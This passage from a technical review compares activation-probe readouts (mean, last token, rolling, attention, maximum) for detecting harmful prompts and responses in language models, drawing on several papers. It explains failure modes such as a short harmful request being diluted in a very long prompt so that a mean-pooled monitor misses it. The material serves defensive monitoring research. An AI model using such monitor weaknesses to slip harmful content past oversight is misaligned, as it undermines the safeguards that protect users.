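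Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that averages the harmfulness score over all layers and classifies a request as harmful if the result is positive. The table compares it with Llama Guard 3, a separate language model trained to classify unsafe content. Each figure is the percentage of requests that the detector classified correctly.

| Model | Refused harmless, Latent Guard | Refused harmless, Llama Guard 3 | Accepted harmful, Latent Guard | Accepted harmful, Llama Guard 3 |
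|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 84.4 | 93.9 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.5 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 91.6 | 50.0 | 54.6 | 59.4 |

Latent Guard does better in five of the six comparisons, but it still misses about 41% of the accepted harmful requests in Llama-3 and 45% in Qwen2. A group's average score can be positive even when the detector misses many of the requests in it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the two detectors differ in training data and method.

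The harm signal also varies with the kind of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. A probe at the end of the request may therefore need examples of each kind of harm. Latent Guard did worse than Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, and its Qwen2 and Llama-3 versions did particularly badly on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Adding a small number of examples from the relevant category (50 for sexual content, for instance) put it ahead in nearly every category of that dataset.

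### First token, mean and last token

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) found in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* that the last token works better than the mean for classifying prompts. They fit a separate harm direction at each layer and measure the cosine between it and the prompt's state. A small neural network then classifies the prompt from seven features of the resulting sequence of cosines, such as its final value and how steadily it rises from layer to layer.

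| Model | First token | Mean pooling | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.3 | 83.7 | 86.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 82.4 | 87.2 | 89.3 |

The paper describes these figures as F1 on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts. However, the last-token figures for Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B match the paper's averages over eight benchmarks, not its WildGuardMix scores of 86.7 and 87.9. The table therefore probably shows those average F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

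The last token scores 2.1 to 2.6 points higher than the mean, more than the 0.5 points that the paper treats as statistically significant. But the paper defines its harm directions using last-token states, which would put the mean at a disadvantage unless the directions were refitted to mean-pooled states.

The first-token scores are hard to explain. A template marker before the request would have the same state for every prompt, and the request's first word usually reveals little about the rest. If half the prompts were harmful, a classifier that gave every prompt the same answer would have a macro-averaged F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes) of 33. The first word alone is unlikely to raise this to about 80. "First token" may mean something else here, or the figures may use a different form of F1. This also casts doubt on the comparison with the mean, since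 all three columns come from the same experiment.

Mohammad and Bayazıt describe the last token as the end of the prompt, which also leaves unclear whether the prompt includes template markers. If it does, the method may partly detect refusal.

Scores vary much more between benchmarks than between readouts. With a last-token readout, OLMo2-7B scores 98.4 on one set of adversarial prompts, 74.6 on ToxicChat and 73.1 on OpenAI's moderation data. Latent Guard also did poorly on ToxicChat and the OpenAI data, so changing the readout position alone probably won't fix the low scores.

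### Complete exchanges

The choice of readout is different for a monitor that reads the response as well as the request, because its last token is the end of the response. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared four probes on responses that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote itself. One averages the token scores, one reads the last token, and one uses learned attention weights. The fourth, a rolling readout, averages the scores in each short window of neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average.

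The team set thresholds that flagged 1% or 5% of safe responses in a calibration set. They then measured how many harmful and safe responses each probe flagged in the test set.

| Readout | AUROC | Caught, 1% target | False alarms, 1% target | Caught, 5% target | False alarms, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% | 98.6% | 19.0% |
| Last token | 0.972 | 73.7% | 2.5% | 95.4% | 10.4% |
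| Rolling | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% | 96.2% | 12.2% |
| Attention | 0.965 | 85.5% | 3.9% | 96.8% | 14.5% |

The mean probe ranks responses best, but at the 5% target it flags almost four times as many safe responses as intended, so its high catch rate there comes partly from a threshold that is too low. Every probe exceeds both false-alarm targets. At the 1% target, the mean and attention probes have the same false-alarm rate, and the mean probe's catch rate is 4.1 points higher.

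The last token falls much further behind when the probe runs during generation. Guan and colleagues recorded an alarm the first time a score crossed its threshold. They set new thresholds for this test, based on the highest score in each safe calibration response. They give the alarm's position as a percentage of the response's length, and the median position includes only the responses that the probe caught.

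| Readout | Harmful responses caught | Safe responses flagged | Median position of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29.1% |
| Last token | 61.8% | 14.5% | 25.7% |
| Rolling | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14.3% |
| Attention | 82.4% | 4.7% | 15.4% |

The last-token probe misses more harmful responses and flags more safe ones than the other probes. Its score depends on the token the model has just written, so it has many chances to cross the threshold by accident. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms, but the probe would miss even more harmful responses.

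AUROC can also make the rolling readout look worse on complete responses than it is. The readout's score can't fall as the response grows, so its highest score during generation is also its final score. If both tests used the same responses, the threshold that caught 91.3% with 1.7% false alarms during generation would give the same rates on complete responses. That would be better than the mean's 89.6% with 3.9% false alarms, even though the mean has the higher AUROC.

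False alarms matter most when harmful responses are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful. At the rates in the second table, the mean and the rolling readout would each catch about 91 of them, but the mean would also flag about 800 safe responses, compared with 170 for the rolling readout. The last-token readout would catch 62 and flag about 1,440 safe responses. These rates come from a single model, and the gaps may differ in others.

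### High-stakes conversations

Pooling also does better than the last token at detecting conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained probes on short texts written by GPT-4o and tested them on six different datasets, including medical notes, tool use and conversations about mental health. In Llama-3.3-70B, learned attention, a softmax-weighted average and the plain mean did best, with small differences between them, while the last token did consistently poorly. The mean also beat the last token on the high-stakes conversations in the earlier tests of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

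The softmax readout gives tokens with higher scores more weight:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \frac{e^{s_i/\varphi}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\varphi}}\, s_i$$

For scores of 10, 0, 0 and 0, the result is 7.1 when $\varphi = 5$, the value used in the paper. The mean is 2.5 and the maximum is 10. A larger $\varphi$ brings the result closer to the mean, and a smaller one brings it closer to the maximum.

The paper suggests that the last-token probe fails because the stakes often depend on every token in the conversation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the last token can attend to all of them. A mismatch between training and test texts probably matters too, as it did for the last-token probes for deception and long reasoning. The training texts are questions, responses, statements and prompts of about 20 to 200 words, whereas the test texts include long conversations and medical records.

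Taking the maximum nearly matched the better readouts on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may be enough to reveal the stakes. But individual words can mislead a probe. Even the attention probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

The plain mean outperformed the other readouts when training data was scarce. Learned attention needed more examples to overtake it, probably because it has to fit its attention weights as well as the harm direction.

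### Very long prompts

Averaging works much worse when a short harmful request sits in a very long prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts and conversations, but the long test prompts were mostly code and approached Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The table gives the percentages of cyberattack requests missed and harmless prompts flagged.

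| Readout | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear probe | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 | 63.32 | 8.20 |
| Highest moving average, linear probe | 11.37 | 1.73 | 13.55 | 5.41 | 75.41 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 | 35.91 | 3.28 |
| Maximum per attention head | 15.31 | 0.4 | 7.76 | 30.50 | 3.28 |
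| Rolling attention | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 | 26.25 | 11.48 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 29.34 | 4.92 |

A mean-pooled probe misses 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, as we would expect if the other tokens dilute the harmful request's score. Suppose each of the request's 100 tokens scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags prompts that average above 0. A 1,000-token prompt containing the request averages 0.1, so the probe flags it. A 900,000-token prompt containing the same request averages −0.999, almost the same as a harmless prompt's −1, so the probe misses it.

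The harmful request could come at the start, near the end or at the very end of the long prompts. When it comes first, nearly all the other tokens can attend to it, so a mean-pooled probe should detect it if their states retain a strong sign of it. But the probe missed 99% of all long attacks. Unless very few of the test prompts began with the request, later tokens about code evidently don't score as harmful just because they can attend to it.

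The maximum has the opposite problem, because a longer prompt gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. If a probe wrongly flags one harmless token in a million, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. The false-alarm rate also varies greatly with how the probe scores tokens. Taking the maximum for each attention head flagged 7.76% of the long harmless prompts in one version and 82.14% in another with 20 heads.

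The first two rows of the table are the most direct evidence about the readout itself, because both probes learn to score tokens through a mean. The second then replaces the mean with a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token:

$$m_j = \tfrac12 s_j + \tfrac12 m_{j-1}$$

This rule keeps the highest value of $m_j$. It nearly eliminates missed long attacks, but it raises the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 13.55% on harmless long prompts and from 8% to 75% on harmless conversations about security. One high-scoring token can raise $m_j$ a lot, so the rule behaves much like a maximum over token scores.

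Rolling attention takes a weighted average of token scores in each ten-token window, using learned weights, and keeps the highest result. In an unweighted average, one token scoring 5 and nine scoring −1 give −0.4, while ten tokens scoring 3 give 3. Averaging within a window therefore reduces the effect of one misleading word without diluting a request across the whole prompt. Learned weights weaken this protection because they can concentrate on one token.

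Both kinds of error can also occur in shorter prompts. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) found that a probe read at the final token can miss a harmful request that the same probe detects at the request's own tokens, but taking the maximum score over all tokens flags safe prompts too.

When trained on long prompts, ordinary attention catches long attacks almost as well as the maximum does, with far fewer false alarms. But this training took 22 times as much compute in these experiments. The poor results for attention trained on short prompts therefore reflect a failure to transfer to longer text rather than a limit of attention itself.

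These figures also depend on the thresholds, which the researchers chose on short prompts, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. With a threshold chosen for long prompts, the mean-pooled probe could catch more attacks, though it would have to detect tiny differences. The multi-turn false-alarm rates are imprecise. Every percentage in that column is a multiple of 1/61, so the set probably contains only 61 conversations, and the gap between 3.28% and 11.48% is a difference of only five conversations.

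The comparison has no last-token probe, so it can't show whether a last-token readout would handle a million-token prompt better than the mean.

### Probes as a first filter

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. If the software blocks the user, even 1% may be too high. At that rate, the best probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. The paper describes rates of 20% to 40% as reasonable if an alarm only sends the case to a classifier that uses more compute, and its probes catch far more cases at those rates.

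The two-stage system in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* accepts the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sends the other cases to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges are wide.

A second stage can correct false alarms more easily than missed cases, because it never receives prompts that the probe confidently classifies as harmless. In the 900,000-token example, the mean score of −0.999 is so close to a harmless score of −1 that the system would not send the prompt for a second check. A maximum-based probe would send it, but false alarms at this length take a lot of compute because the second model has to process the entire prompt again. At the rates in the table, a linear probe that uses the highest moving average would send that model eleven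 times as many harmless long prompts as rolling attention would.
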